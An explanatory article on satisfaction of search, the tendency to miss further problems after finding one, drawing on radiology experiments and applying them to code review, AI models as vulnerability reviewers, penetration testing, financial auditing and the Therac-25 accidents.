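# Satisfaction of search in debugging, security auditing and AI red-teaming

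## How finding one problem can hide the next

Satisfaction of search is the tendency to miss further problems after finding one. Radiologists first described it in people reading X-rays, and psychologists later reproduced it with students looking for letters on a screen. Programmers hunting for bugs, auditors checking accounts and researchers probing AI models also search for an unknown number of problems, so they might make the same error. Few studies have tested this directly, and most of the evidence about how the error happens comes from people looking at images.

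*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article on breast imaging, describes a typical but hypothetical case. A woman comes for a mammogram after an ultrasound at another clinic showed a suspicious lesion in her left breast. The radiologist finds the lesion in the same place, and an AI tool rates it as high risk. The radiologist then stops looking and misses a small cluster of irregular calcium specks in the other breast, a possible sign of early cancer. The article classifies this as a related error, "satisfaction of report", because an earlier report had directed the radiologist to the lesion.

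### Measuring the effect

The name goes back to a 1962 paper by Tuddenham. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the idea that the first find "satisfied" the observer, who then stopped searching before finding everything. The first controlled test came nearly thirty years later.

In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues added a simulated nodule, a small round growth, to images that already contained a real ("native") lesion elsewhere. Readers saw each image with and without the nodule. Only their answers about the native lesion counted, and that lesion was identical in both versions. The researchers measured accuracy with a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, so readers could not improve their score just by reporting more. Average accuracy on the native lesions fell when the nodule was present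 (p = 0.025). When all readers were pooled into one curve, the evidence for this fall was weaker (p = 0.080). The design depends on knowing that the second lesion is there, which is also an advantage of auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in an AI model for others to find.

Psychologists now often call the effect a subsequent search miss, a name that doesn't assume a cause. One missed target is weak evidence of the effect, because people routinely miss 5–10% of clearly visible letters even in very simple displays, according to *Errors in visual search*. The standard measure is therefore the rate at which people find a target when it is alone, minus the rate at which they find it after finding another target in the same display.

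In an invented example, a reader finds target B in 60% of the images where it is the only target. The same reader then checks 1,000 images that contain both A and B. In 790 of them, the reader finds A first or finds only A. The reader goes on to find B in 330 of those 790, or 42%, so the loss appears to be 18 percentage points.

Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, traced part of that loss to an artefact of the calculation. It counts only images where the reader found A first. This excludes images where the reader found B first, which tend to be those where B was easy to spot, while the comparison figure for B alone still includes its easy cases.

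Suppose, in the invented example, that finding A had no effect on finding B, and that the reader finds A in 90% of images and B in 60%. The reader would then find both targets in 540 of the 1,000 images and only A in 360. If B came first in a quarter of the 540, B followed A in the other 405. The standard calculation gives 405 out of 765, or 53%, and so reports a seven-point loss where none exists. Only 11 of the 18 points need an explanation. In general, if *b* is the rate of finding B alone and *s* is the share of double finds in which A came first, the rate to expect when there is no effect is

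*bs* / (*bs* + 1 − *b*).

When Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own experiments, with 59 students in all, statistically significant effects disappeared. In a third data set, from another laboratory, the effect shrank by about half but remained. Radiology studies avoid the bias if they count every image, but some did not. In one of these, the effect was significant only when the analysis left out the 15% of cases in which readers had missed the added lesion.

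A lower detection rate may also mean that readers saw abnormalities just as well but became less willing to report them. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the nodule experiment on digital images, with 20 radiologists and 64 chest radiographs. The nodule no longer reduced accuracy on the other abnormalities (p = 0.93), but it did make readers less willing to report them (p < 0.001), although they spent as long on each image. The team reanalysed its older, film-based studies and found the same reluctance there, along with a loss of accuracy. The researchers could not say why the effect had changed.

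### Quitting early

Early tests did not support Tuddenham's explanation. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten observers. In a typical 46-second reading, the observers found the nodule at 18 seconds and the native lesion at 25, and their total search time was the same for images with two lesions, one or none. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) tracked the eye movements of 20 radiologists. The radiologists looked at the lesions they missed for 7.8 seconds when a nodule was present and 7.45 seconds when it was absent, so they were failing to report lesions they had looked at.

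Total time doesn't show how long a reader spends looking for further abnormalities, though, because it includes the time spent examining and reporting the first one. A later study of chest CT scans, which show the body in slices, measured the two separately. When a nodule was added, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest.

In the newest test, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026, *Satisfaction of search*) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene held an easy face, a hard face, both or neither, and participants had to find every face at an average pace of 30 seconds per scene. Sixty people recruited online found 58.3% of the hard faces when these were alone and 48.1% when an easy face was also present. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% and 50.0%, respectively. Both groups still showed the effect after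 Becker's correction.

The online participants also stopped searching sooner after finding a face. They gave up after 16.5 seconds when they found nothing in a scene with one hard face, but after 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face and missed the hard one, not counting the time they took to report the first find. People who kept looking longer after a find tended to lose fewer hard faces, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.32).

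This is good evidence that early quitting can cause the error, but not that the quitting was careless. Of the 60 scenes each online participant saw, 36 held an easy face, and a third of those also held a hard one. Of the 24 scenes without an easy face, half held a hard one. Finding an easy face therefore made a hard one less likely, so a searcher who knew the proportions would have had some reason to move on sooner. Participants got no feedback during the main session, however, and may never have noticed the proportions. Hollingworth and colleagues list the rarity of two-face scenes among the possible reasons their result differs from earlier ones, along with time pressure and the heavy camouflage, which made it hard to know when a search was complete. Large programs resemble the forest scenes in that a reader can rarely tell when nothing is left to find, but applying the result to them is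 still an argument by analogy.

### More of the same, and a mind already busy

A second explanation, perceptual set, holds that finding one target tunes the searcher to look for similar ones. The best evidence for it is a simulated baggage check with close to 100 possible targets, described in the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021). People missed fewer second targets when these shared a colour or a category with the first, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical ones, so a lack of similarity cannot explain every miss. At the time of the review, no eye-tracking study had varied the similarity of the targets.

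The remaining explanation, resource depletion, is that the first find takes up attention or working memory, the small store of things a person can hold in mind at once. When experimenters removed the first target once people had found it, people missed fewer second targets. Clutter around a second target made it harder to find, but clutter around a lone target made no difference. People also tended to miss a second target if their eyes landed on it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first.

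Eye-tracking fits this account fairly well, because many searchers look straight at what they miss. In one chest X-ray study, readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. With simple letter displays, people had looked at only about half of the second targets they missed. They may not have looked at the rest because they quit early, but people whose attention is occupied may also take in less from the edge of vision. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers describe aloud what they were attending to as they read 58 radiographs. Adamo and colleagues take these reports as a sign that readers more often failed to recognise a lesion than considered and dismissed it. Talking also reduced the effect, perhaps because it made readers more deliberate.

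Adamo and colleagues try to combine the explanations. They propose that the searcher holds the first find in working memory as a template. Until the template fades, it steers attention towards similar things and leaves less capacity for anything else. They describe the theory as largely untested. Practical remedies have also been disappointing. Software that marked suspicious areas did not change the number of misses in one comparison, and contrast dyes, which make some regions of an image stand out, increased it.

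### When something else explains the miss

Every search has a stopping rule, the stated or unstated condition under which it ends. Some stopping rules are sound. In the experiment reported in *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, people knew that no display held more than three targets, so they could safely stop after finding the third. Software has no known maximum number of problems. A programmer or tester who reports one problem and leaves another may have done so because of satisfaction of search, but four other reasons can lead to the same result.

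A reviewer who finds a security hole in a proposed code change may send it back without reading the rest, because one flaw is enough for the decision. One way to test for this is to ask the reviewer for a complete list of flaws. If the reviewer then finds the second flaw as often as people who review code containing only that flaw, the short search was a choice. Satisfaction of search persists even when people are trying to find everything, as the participants in the forest experiment were. In practice, the distinction can be hard to draw. A radiologist whose aim is to separate normal images from abnormal ones has met that aim after finding one abnormality. Clients and testers similarly disagree over when a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system, is finished.

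The task may also cover only one goal. A programmer whose job is to speed up a login page does not notice a rounding error in the invoices. Radiologists similarly miss incidental findings, such as pneumonia on a scan for lung cancer. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, note that this happens at an undesirably high rate despite instructions to report such findings. *How did I miss that?* distinguishes these misses from satisfaction of search, in which people miss something they are looking for because they have already found something else. Comparing programmers who have found the cause of the slow login with programmers who have not can show which error occurred. If both groups overlook the rounding error equally often, the scope of the task explains the miss.

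Masking occurs when one fault prevents another from having a visible effect, so that nobody can see the second until the first is fixed, however carefully they search. For example, a program that crashes while loading its settings never reaches a faulty calculation that comes afterwards. To test for masking, leave the crash in place and give the tester the exact input that should trigger the faulty calculation. If the wrong result still cannot appear, the first fault is masking the second, but if it does appear, the second fault could have been found without fixing the first. Fixing the crash and checking whether the tester then finds the second fault is an ambiguous test, because removing the first target also helped people in the letter experiments, where nothing was masked.

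Finally, attention may have fallen with time or position. A reviewer reading twenty files in order might skim the last five. To test for this, researchers can put the same flaw in a late file, with no earlier flaw to find, and see whether reviewers miss it just as often. They can also move the file to the front, as experiments on file order in code review do. Fatigue and satisfaction of search can also occur together. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017), 20 radiologists near the end of a working day read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule. Because they were tired for both readings, tiredness alone could not explain a difference between the two.

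## Debugging and reviewing code

Debugging usually starts from a symptom, such as a crash or a wrong total, and tends to end when the symptom goes away. It is easy to check that the symptom is gone, but the program may still have other faults.

Suppose a shop's daily sales report crashes. The programmer finds a line that divides the day's takings by the number of orders, sees that the number was zero, and adds a check so that the report prints an average of zero instead. The report runs, and the programmer moves on. But a colleague had copied the same line into the weekly report, which will crash the first time the shop closes for a week. The order count was also wrong, because an overnight import had lost that day's orders. The new check hides this second problem, because the next time an import fails, the report will print an average of zero instead of crashing.

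This is satisfaction of search only if the programmer meant to find everything wrong with the report, but the same routine helps either way. The programmer first reruns every test, not just the one that failed, because the fix may have broken something and because code that the crash used to block can now run. The programmer then looks for the same mistake elsewhere. A text search for the copied line will find the copy in the weekly report, but if someone has since edited it, the programmer has to look for the pattern instead, here any division by a count that could be zero. Finally, the programmer checks that the fix removed the cause by asking why the count was zero on a day when the shop had customers.

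Searching for other instances of a fixed bug matters most in security, because attackers can search for them too. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*, quotes an account that says AI models find unknown security holes partly by "looking at past fixes to find similar bugs that weren't addressed". A commenter objected that this only finds new instances of known kinds of bug, and that older software could do it. But a team that has just fixed one instance needs to find the others.

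Fixes also fail fairly often. Snyk (2026), a security-tools company, had leading AI models repair about 150 real samples of vulnerable code. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each produced a fix that was both secure and functional 72–75% of the time. The rest either left the code vulnerable or broke the program, so at most about a quarter of the fixes were insecure. Snyk was also promoting its own product, and the models scored higher when they used it.

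### Does finding one bug hide another?

In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it is added to the main program. The reviewer has no symptom to start from, has to decide when to stop, and often reads the files in the order the review software lists them.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests, or proposed changes, from 138 Java projects. Files listed later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the number of lines changed. They then asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review a change of five files, with one bug in the first file and an unrelated one in the last. The "discount bug" denied some customers a discount that the documentation promised them. The "shipping bug" was a missing command that made the program add a second surcharge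 to British orders. About half the participants saw the two files in swapped positions.

When the file with the discount bug came first, 34 of 56 people found the bug (61%), but when it came last, only 18 of 50 did (36%). This is a 64% fall in the odds, not the probability, of finding it. For the shipping bug, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise the shipping bug, a missing command, as a familiar pattern, while the discount bug takes more effort to find because they have to compare the code with its documentation.

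The detailed results suggest that the drop on the last file came from falling attention rather than satisfaction of search. Satisfaction of search could in principle have caused it, because the last file always came after a file with another bug in it. But among people who never found the shipping bug, 19 of 32 found the discount bug when it came first and 7 of 24 when it came last, so they did worse on the later file without having found the other planted bug. Participants also had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average, and the last for 6.1.

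The full results allow a more direct check:

| | Found the shipping bug | Missed the shipping bug |
|---|---|---|
| **Found the discount bug** | 26 | 26 |
| **Missed the discount bug** | 24 | 30 |

Half of those who found the discount bug also found the shipping bug, compared with 44% of those who missed the discount bug. Satisfaction of search would tend to make the first figure lower than the second. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether finding one bug was linked to finding the other and reported p = 0.888. A standard test on the table gives p of about 0.57. Neither result is evidence of a link.

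Differences in skill could still be hiding a loss. For example, half the reviewers might be careful and find each bug 70% of the time, while the other half are hasty and find each bug 30% of the time. If finding one bug had no effect on finding the other, people who found the discount bug would find the shipping bug 58% of the time, compared with 42% for people who missed it, because those who found the first bug are more likely to be careful reviewers. If the real participants differed this much, their 50% would be eight points lower than their skill should have produced. To find out, researchers would have to give some reviewers the same code with only one of the bugs, as the radiologists did with their lesions, but every participant here got both. Fregnan and colleagues also told people to review as they normally would, so some may have stopped after one bug because that was enough to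 send the change back.

The effect of file order looks much smaller in project histories. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it did so as part of a bug fix, which they identified from words such as "fix" or "crash" in the programmers' notes. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position had a missed bug. The overall association was very weak (r = 0.022), and order may not be the cause, because only large pull requests have a thirtieth file.

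Pull request size may matter more than file order. Each extra file in a pull request was associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment. *Empirical analysis of security related code reviews in npm packages* cites a similar result from the Chromium project, where reviewers identified vulnerabilities less often when a change touched more directories. Rahman and colleagues suggest that review software should show which files a reviewer has opened or marked as read, which would give reviewers a simple coverage target. Comments are a poor measure of coverage, since files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more comments than other files.

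### Starting from someone else's findings

Code reviewers can often see what a colleague has already found. In the breast-imaging example, an earlier report drew the radiologist's attention to one lesion and away from another. A visible comment on one bug might similarly draw a reviewer's attention away from others.

In *Primers or Reminders*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this with 85 developers. They told each developer to review one of two programs and find as many bugs as possible in as little time as possible. Each program contained two bugs of one type and one of another, and about half the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type.

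In one program, both bugs were failures to check for a missing value, which reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 people who saw the comment about one bug, 13 found the other, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see the comment. In the other program, both bugs were errors in handling unusual cases, and the comment made no significant difference. Of the 22 reviewers who saw it, 12 missed the second bug. Because many reviewers missed the second bug even when shown the first, it is worth deliberately searching for copies of a known bug.

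The comments did not significantly reduce the number of people who found the other type of bug. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and do not distract, but their data are also compatible with a sizeable loss. In the missing-value program, 67% of those who saw the comment found the other type of bug, compared with 82% of those who did not. In the second program, the figures were 59% and 64%. Groups of around 20 people are too small to rule out a real loss of 15 points, which would be about as large as the losses in the forest-scene experiment. Spadini and colleagues also found no significant effect of finding one bug on a person's chance of finding another, although differences in skill make that comparison uncertain too.

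A complete automated review seems to narrow the search more than a single comment does. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Most did several reviews under different conditions, such as working unaided or starting from a review by ChatGPT. The developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points and mostly stayed near the places it had flagged. Across 24 reviews of each kind, they commented on 484 different lines when they worked unaided and 371 when they started from ChatGPT's review.

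The developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems with or without ChatGPT's review. That is a poor result for the reviews with help, because ChatGPT had already found 42% of the problems on average. If the developers had also found half of what ChatGPT missed, they would have reached about 71%. They may have searched less when they had help, or ChatGPT may have flagged mostly problems that people find anyway, which would have left less to gain. The narrower spread of comments suggests that searching less was at least part of the reason.

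Developers who started from ChatGPT's review did not save time, because they had to check its comments against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments.

### AI reviewers

An AI model does not get tired or bored, but it still has to decide when its list of problems is complete. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, gave five language models program files containing one, three, five or nine planted security flaws, together with a list of 25 common types. The instructions told the models to identify all the vulnerabilities. The researchers then measured recall, the share of the flaws present that a search finds. The results for Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest model overall, differed sharply between the programming languages C and Python:

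| Flaws planted | Recall in C | Average number found in C | Recall in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.9 | 51% |
| 3 | 62% | 1.9 | 40% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7 | 51% |
| 9 | 46% | 4.2 | 59% |

Llama named about four flaws in C files that were supposed to contain nine, so it did not stop at its first find, but its recall still fell by half. In C++ and JavaScript, all five models also had lower recall with nine flaws than with one. Mistral's Python results exactly match its C results, presumably because of a copying error. The other four models all did worse in Python with three flaws than with one, then recovered most or all of the loss by nine. If a first find generally made models stop looking, it is hard to see why Python would be an exception.

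The way the researchers planted the flaws could also explain much of the fall. They had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrite each file to include the flaws, and they don't describe checking that it succeeded. Adding nine subtle flaws at once is harder than adding one. If Qwen added only about half of the nine, a reviewer that still found 94% of the flaws actually present would score 46%, as Llama did. As a reviewer, Qwen found only 15% of the nine flaws it had supposedly planted in each C file.

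Even if every flaw was present, the files with nine flaws may have included harder types of flaw than the files with one. Pushkar and colleagues did not compare how often a model reports the same flaw with and without others in the file, so their results cannot show that finding one flaw caused a model to miss another. The researchers attribute the misses to "count bias", a tendency to give the wrong number of answers when a question has several.

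*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models searched ten small JavaScript projects five times each, in five configurations. The researchers work for Snyk and used 44 findings from the company's own scanner as the answer key, so the scores measure agreement with that scanner rather than accuracy. The configuration with the highest recall matched 81% of the key.

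According to Tal and colleagues, the models found representative problems but failed to list the repeats. Their main example, a to-do list application, only partly supports this. It had several places where an attacker could misuse a file name to reach files outside the intended folder. Opus 4.6 at high effort, the best-scoring configuration on that application, missed all of these flaws in all five runs, so they were not repeats of something it had found. Its results on missing limits on resource use fit the claim better, since it caught one in three. The scoring also gave credit for naming the right type of flaw even if the location was wrong, which may have hidden other missed repeats.

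The scanner also had gaps. In the same application, every run of every model reported a database flaw that was missing from Snyk's answer key. Tal and colleagues think the flaw is probably real. They recommend using both the scanner and the models, since the scanner is better at listing every instance of a known pattern and the models can find flaws its rules do not cover. All the models in these two studies now have successors, so the recall figures are probably out of date.

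### Fresh reviewers and the flaws nobody found

An obvious remedy for a reviewer stopping too soon is to add a fresh reviewer, meaning a person or AI system that has not seen the earlier findings. Thirty developers were hired to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better.

The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gives an idea of how much extra reviewers add. One participant in four found both planted bugs. If two participants chosen at random had pooled their findings, they would have had both bugs 54% of the time, and three would have had both 74% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewers work separately. More generally, if each reviewer has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of *k* independent reviewers finds it is

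1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If five reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting a flaw, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will find it. If each has only a 10% chance, the figure is 41%. Adding reviewers helps much more when a flaw is missed through bad luck or early stopping than when hardly anyone knows how to recognise it.

But reviewers who work separately lose the reminders that helped so much with the missing-value bugs. Teams can get both benefits by having people search separately first and then share their findings, so everyone can look again for copies of the bugs found.

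Separate searches also make it possible to estimate how many flaws remain, using capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws and reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. B has found 6 of A's 12, or half. If B also found half of all the flaws in the program, B's 10 must be half the total, so the estimate is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, leaving an estimated 4 undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers had shared 5 flaws instead of 6, the estimate would be 7 undiscovered flaws, and with 7 shared it would be about 2.

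The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Real flaws vary in difficulty, which usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 20% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 20 flaws, and they share about 14, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 29 when the true number is 40. The reviewers would believe that about 3 flaws remained when there were about 14.

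Satisfaction of search can cause the same problem. If two reviewers each find the one glaring flaw in a program and stop, the estimate is 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, which implies that no flaws remain. Running the same AI model twice can be just as misleading. In the tests by Tal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 of Snyk's 44 findings in all five runs. Capture–recapture on any two of those runs, counting only the matched findings, would give 25 × 25 / 25 = 25 and suggest that the search was complete, even though it missed 19 of Snyk's findings. A different model, a scanner or a person with different experience is more likely to miss different things, which improves both the search and the estimate.

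## Penetration tests, financial audits and accident investigations

Code reviewers mostly decide for themselves when to stop. Penetration testers, financial auditors and accident investigators usually work to a contract, a professional standard or a manual, so it is easier to see what ends their searches. Some of these rules end the search at the first success, but under auditing standards a first finding is a reason to look further. Almost nobody has run experiments on satisfaction of search in these fields, so the evidence comes mainly from rules, disputes and case histories.

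### When one break-in is enough

In a penetration test, a client authorises someone to attack its systems to learn what a real intruder could do. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as trying to breach "some, or all" of a system's security with an adversary's tools and techniques. The definition does not specify how much the tester should try to breach.

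Two security specialists, Johannes Ullrich and Daniel Miessler, argued about this in 2009. According to Miessler's summary in a mailing-list message, quoted in a reply by Payton (2009), Ullrich thought a test was incomplete and poor if it stopped once it reached its goal, such as copying a database. He thought a good tester would go on to find as many vulnerabilities as possible. Payton leaned the same way, arguing that breaking into many parts of an organization encourages fixes in many departments.

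Miessler replied that reaching the goal is the whole job. His model was an elite military unit that tries to break into a base to test its security. If the team gets in at the first attempt, its report describes that route, explains how to close it and perhaps mentions a few other things. A client who wants a full list of weaknesses should buy a vulnerability assessment, which is a separate service. An earlier essay, *The Difference Between a Vulnerability Assessment and a Penetration Test* (Miessler, 2005), describes an imaginary team that had come in through the east fence and had no reason to check the other fences. Miessler wrote that a tester who found a way to the goal within 20 minutes would have succeeded.

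Suppose an intruder could reach a client's customer database through an unpatched server, an administrator's weak password or a flaw in the website. The tester gets in through the server and copies a few records as proof. The client patches the server and assumes the problem is solved. If an intruder has an independent 50% chance of finding each route, the patch reduces the chance of a break-in from 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, to 1 − 0.5², or 75%. The real improvement may be larger, because testers tend to find the easiest route first, but the other two routes are still open.

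Ullrich is right that this client still has most of the problem, but the tester did what the client asked, as Miessler says. The test also showed that someone could copy customer records without being stopped, which a list of flaws would not have shown. The short search was deliberate, like that of a code reviewer who rejects a change after finding one flaw. The client's mistake was to read a report about one route as if it covered them all.

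Clients can easily make that mistake, because the industry still uses the term both ways. NHS Digital's *Data Security Standard 9* describes a penetration test as having a defined goal, such as getting into an administrator's account. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site, expects a penetration test to report every vulnerability the tester identified, and uses "red team exercise" for an attack with a set goal. Knowles, Baron and McGarr found in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* that clients were receiving ambiguous and inconsistent services.

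One compromise is for the tester to reach the goal, treat that route as closed and start again, until time runs out. Another is to continue from wherever the first flaw leads. TrustedSec, a testing firm, gives an example in which a tester who continued after finding weak login details found six more problems, including unrestricted file uploads and a configuration file containing unencrypted sensitive information. Although one fault can mask another in debugging, here the first flaw gave the tester access to places where more could be found. However, the example comes from a company that sells such tests, and it doesn't show how often continuing uncovers more problems.

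Clients sometimes have good reasons to stop early. Rapid7, another security company, describes a test in which its staff posed as IT support and phoned employees of a law firm. They took control of a workstation and cracked the password of a powerful administrator account. When they asked what to do next, the client told them to stop phoning employees because they had already demonstrated the risk.

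### Coverage targets

A coverage target is a list or measure of what a searcher must examine before stopping, regardless of what they have already found. For example, a penetration tester who breaks in on the first morning must still work through the rest of the list.

FedRAMP (2022), the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, set such a target in its penetration-testing guidance. Testers had to assess every component within an agreed boundary and consider six kinds of attack, including phishing the provider's staff, attacking from the public internet and using one customer's account to break into another's. Anyone who left out a kind of attack had to explain why in both the test plan and the final report.

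FedRAMP is now replacing the process that guidance belongs to. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, the 2026 rules let each organisation define what its tests cover, within the boundary of the authorised system, instead of imposing a fixed list of attacks. This makes it easier to fit a test to an unusual system. It also gives the company that would have to fix whatever testers find more say over where they look.

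For websites, many testers work from OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide*, which numbers every test. A widely copied checklist based on the guide, such as hamcodes' *Web Security Testing Guide Checklist*, lets the tester mark each test "Pass", "Fail" or "N/A". OWASP also publishes a standard list of security requirements. Its May 2025 edition has three cumulative levels, as arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* explains, so a client can specify how much a test must cover.

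The weakness of a checklist is that a "Pass" can stand for an afternoon of skilled attempts or for an automated scan that found nothing. Suppose the web address of a bank customer's transaction page ends in an account number, and changing the number brings up someone else's transactions. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, many scanners miss flaws of this kind because they aren't able to detect what the number represents. If a tester marks access control as passed after running such a scan, the gap in testing is harder to notice than if the box were empty. An IBM blog post describes vendors selling low-cost "penetration tests" that are really automated scans, and notes that some official requirements group the two together.

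FedRAMP's 2022 guidance dealt with this by asking for manual work as well as scanning, and for a record of the tests performed and their results. A client can then pick a few tests marked as done and have someone else repeat them.

Even testers who work honestly through a list miss some vulnerabilities. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, tested a medical records system of nearly four million lines of code in four ways. In the first, people wrote and ran tests based on an earlier edition of the OWASP requirements, and in the second, they explored freely, making up tests as they went. The other two used automatic tools, one on the running system and the other on its source code. The source-code tools found the most vulnerabilities, but free exploration found more severe ones, and each method found some that the other three missed.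 The study covered only one system, and students did much of the work, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere. Still, the results are a good reason to leave time for exploration after finishing the list.

### Why auditors assume there are more errors

Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* recommends treating a penetration test as similar to a financial audit. The finance team tracks money daily, and outside auditors check that its processes work. On this view, a single successful attack is also evidence that the organisation's ordinary checks are missing vulnerabilities. Auditors have detailed rules for handling such evidence.

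Under *AS 2810*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of listed-company audits, an auditor "cannot assume that an instance of error or fraud is an isolated occurrence". The auditor keeps a running list of all misstatements except clearly trivial ones. The list must include a best estimate of the total misstatement in the accounts tested, as well as the errors found. If the kind of error suggests that others exist, and together they could be large enough to matter, the auditor must consider changing the audit plan.

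Auditors need an estimate because they rarely check every transaction. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which covers sampling, requires them to project the errors in a sample onto everything from which they drew it. Suppose a company records $8 million of sales invoices. The auditor examines a representative $400,000 of them and finds that they overstate sales by $6,000. The sample is one-twentieth of the total, so the projected overstatement is

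$6,000 × ($8,000,000 / $400,000) = $120,000.

The company offers to correct the $6,000. That would leave an estimated $114,000 of overstatement in the $7.6 million of unexamined invoices. Correcting only the errors in the sample is like patching only the server in the database example.

The auditor compares the projection with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the account could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. If that limit is $100,000, the projection exceeds it. A limit of $130,000 would still give little assurance, because the true error could easily be higher than the projection. If the company then reviews and corrects all its invoices, the auditor still has to check that the corrections are right and whether any errors remain. Managers may also correct only the errors whose correction raises reported profit, which the PCAOB lists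 as a form of bias.

A projection from a few errors is rough. If the $6,000 came from a single wrong invoice in a random sample of 100, the true share of wrong invoices could plausibly be from well under 0.1% to about 5%. The calculation also requires a representative sample. If the auditor had picked the most suspicious invoices, multiplying by 20 would exaggerate the problem.

Under the standard from Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, an auditor may conclude that an error was a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", and must first do extra work to become highly certain that the error doesn't affect the rest of the account. Programmers, by contrast, usually treat a bug as a one-off until another turns up. They could borrow the auditors' method when they have read a random sample of a program. A reviewer who reads 10 of 200 files and finds a missing security check in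 2 of them should expect about 40 files to have the problem. Unlike capture–recapture, this needs only one reviewer, but it doesn't account for flaws the reviewer failed to recognise in the 10 files.

Auditors do not always follow these rules. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo (1986), in *Sample Error Characteristics and Projection of Error to Audit Populations*, found that auditors often treated errors as isolated and left them out when projecting error to the whole population. This is the closest parallel in auditing to satisfaction of search, though the auditors failed to infer further errors rather than failing to see them.

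A second line of research concerns auditors who settle on an explanation too soon. Heiman-Hoffman, Moser and Joseph (1995), in *The Impact of an Auditor's Initial Hypothesis on Subsequent Performance at Identifying Actual Errors*, studied auditors trying to explain unexpected changes in a company's figures. Starting with a wrong hypothesis made them worse at identifying the actual error. This differs from satisfaction of search, which begins with finding a real problem, because an auditor with a wrong hypothesis has not yet found one.

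Neither experiment tested whether finding one misstatement makes an auditor miss a second. Testing this would require the radiologists' design, with a more obvious misstatement in place of the added nodule. Finding the obvious misstatement could make auditors miss the other. But auditors learn to treat an error as a warning, and if that training works, finding the first misstatement might help them find the second.

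### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

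After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected the small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and found that one wrong signal could make the computer register the wrong position. AECL changed the design and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. It also admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

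In March and April 1986, two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the first of these accidents either. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to trigger the fault. If the operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, part of the software did not register the change. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received a fatal overdose because of another software fault. The machine checked the turntable only when a counter was above zero, and the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine skipped the check.

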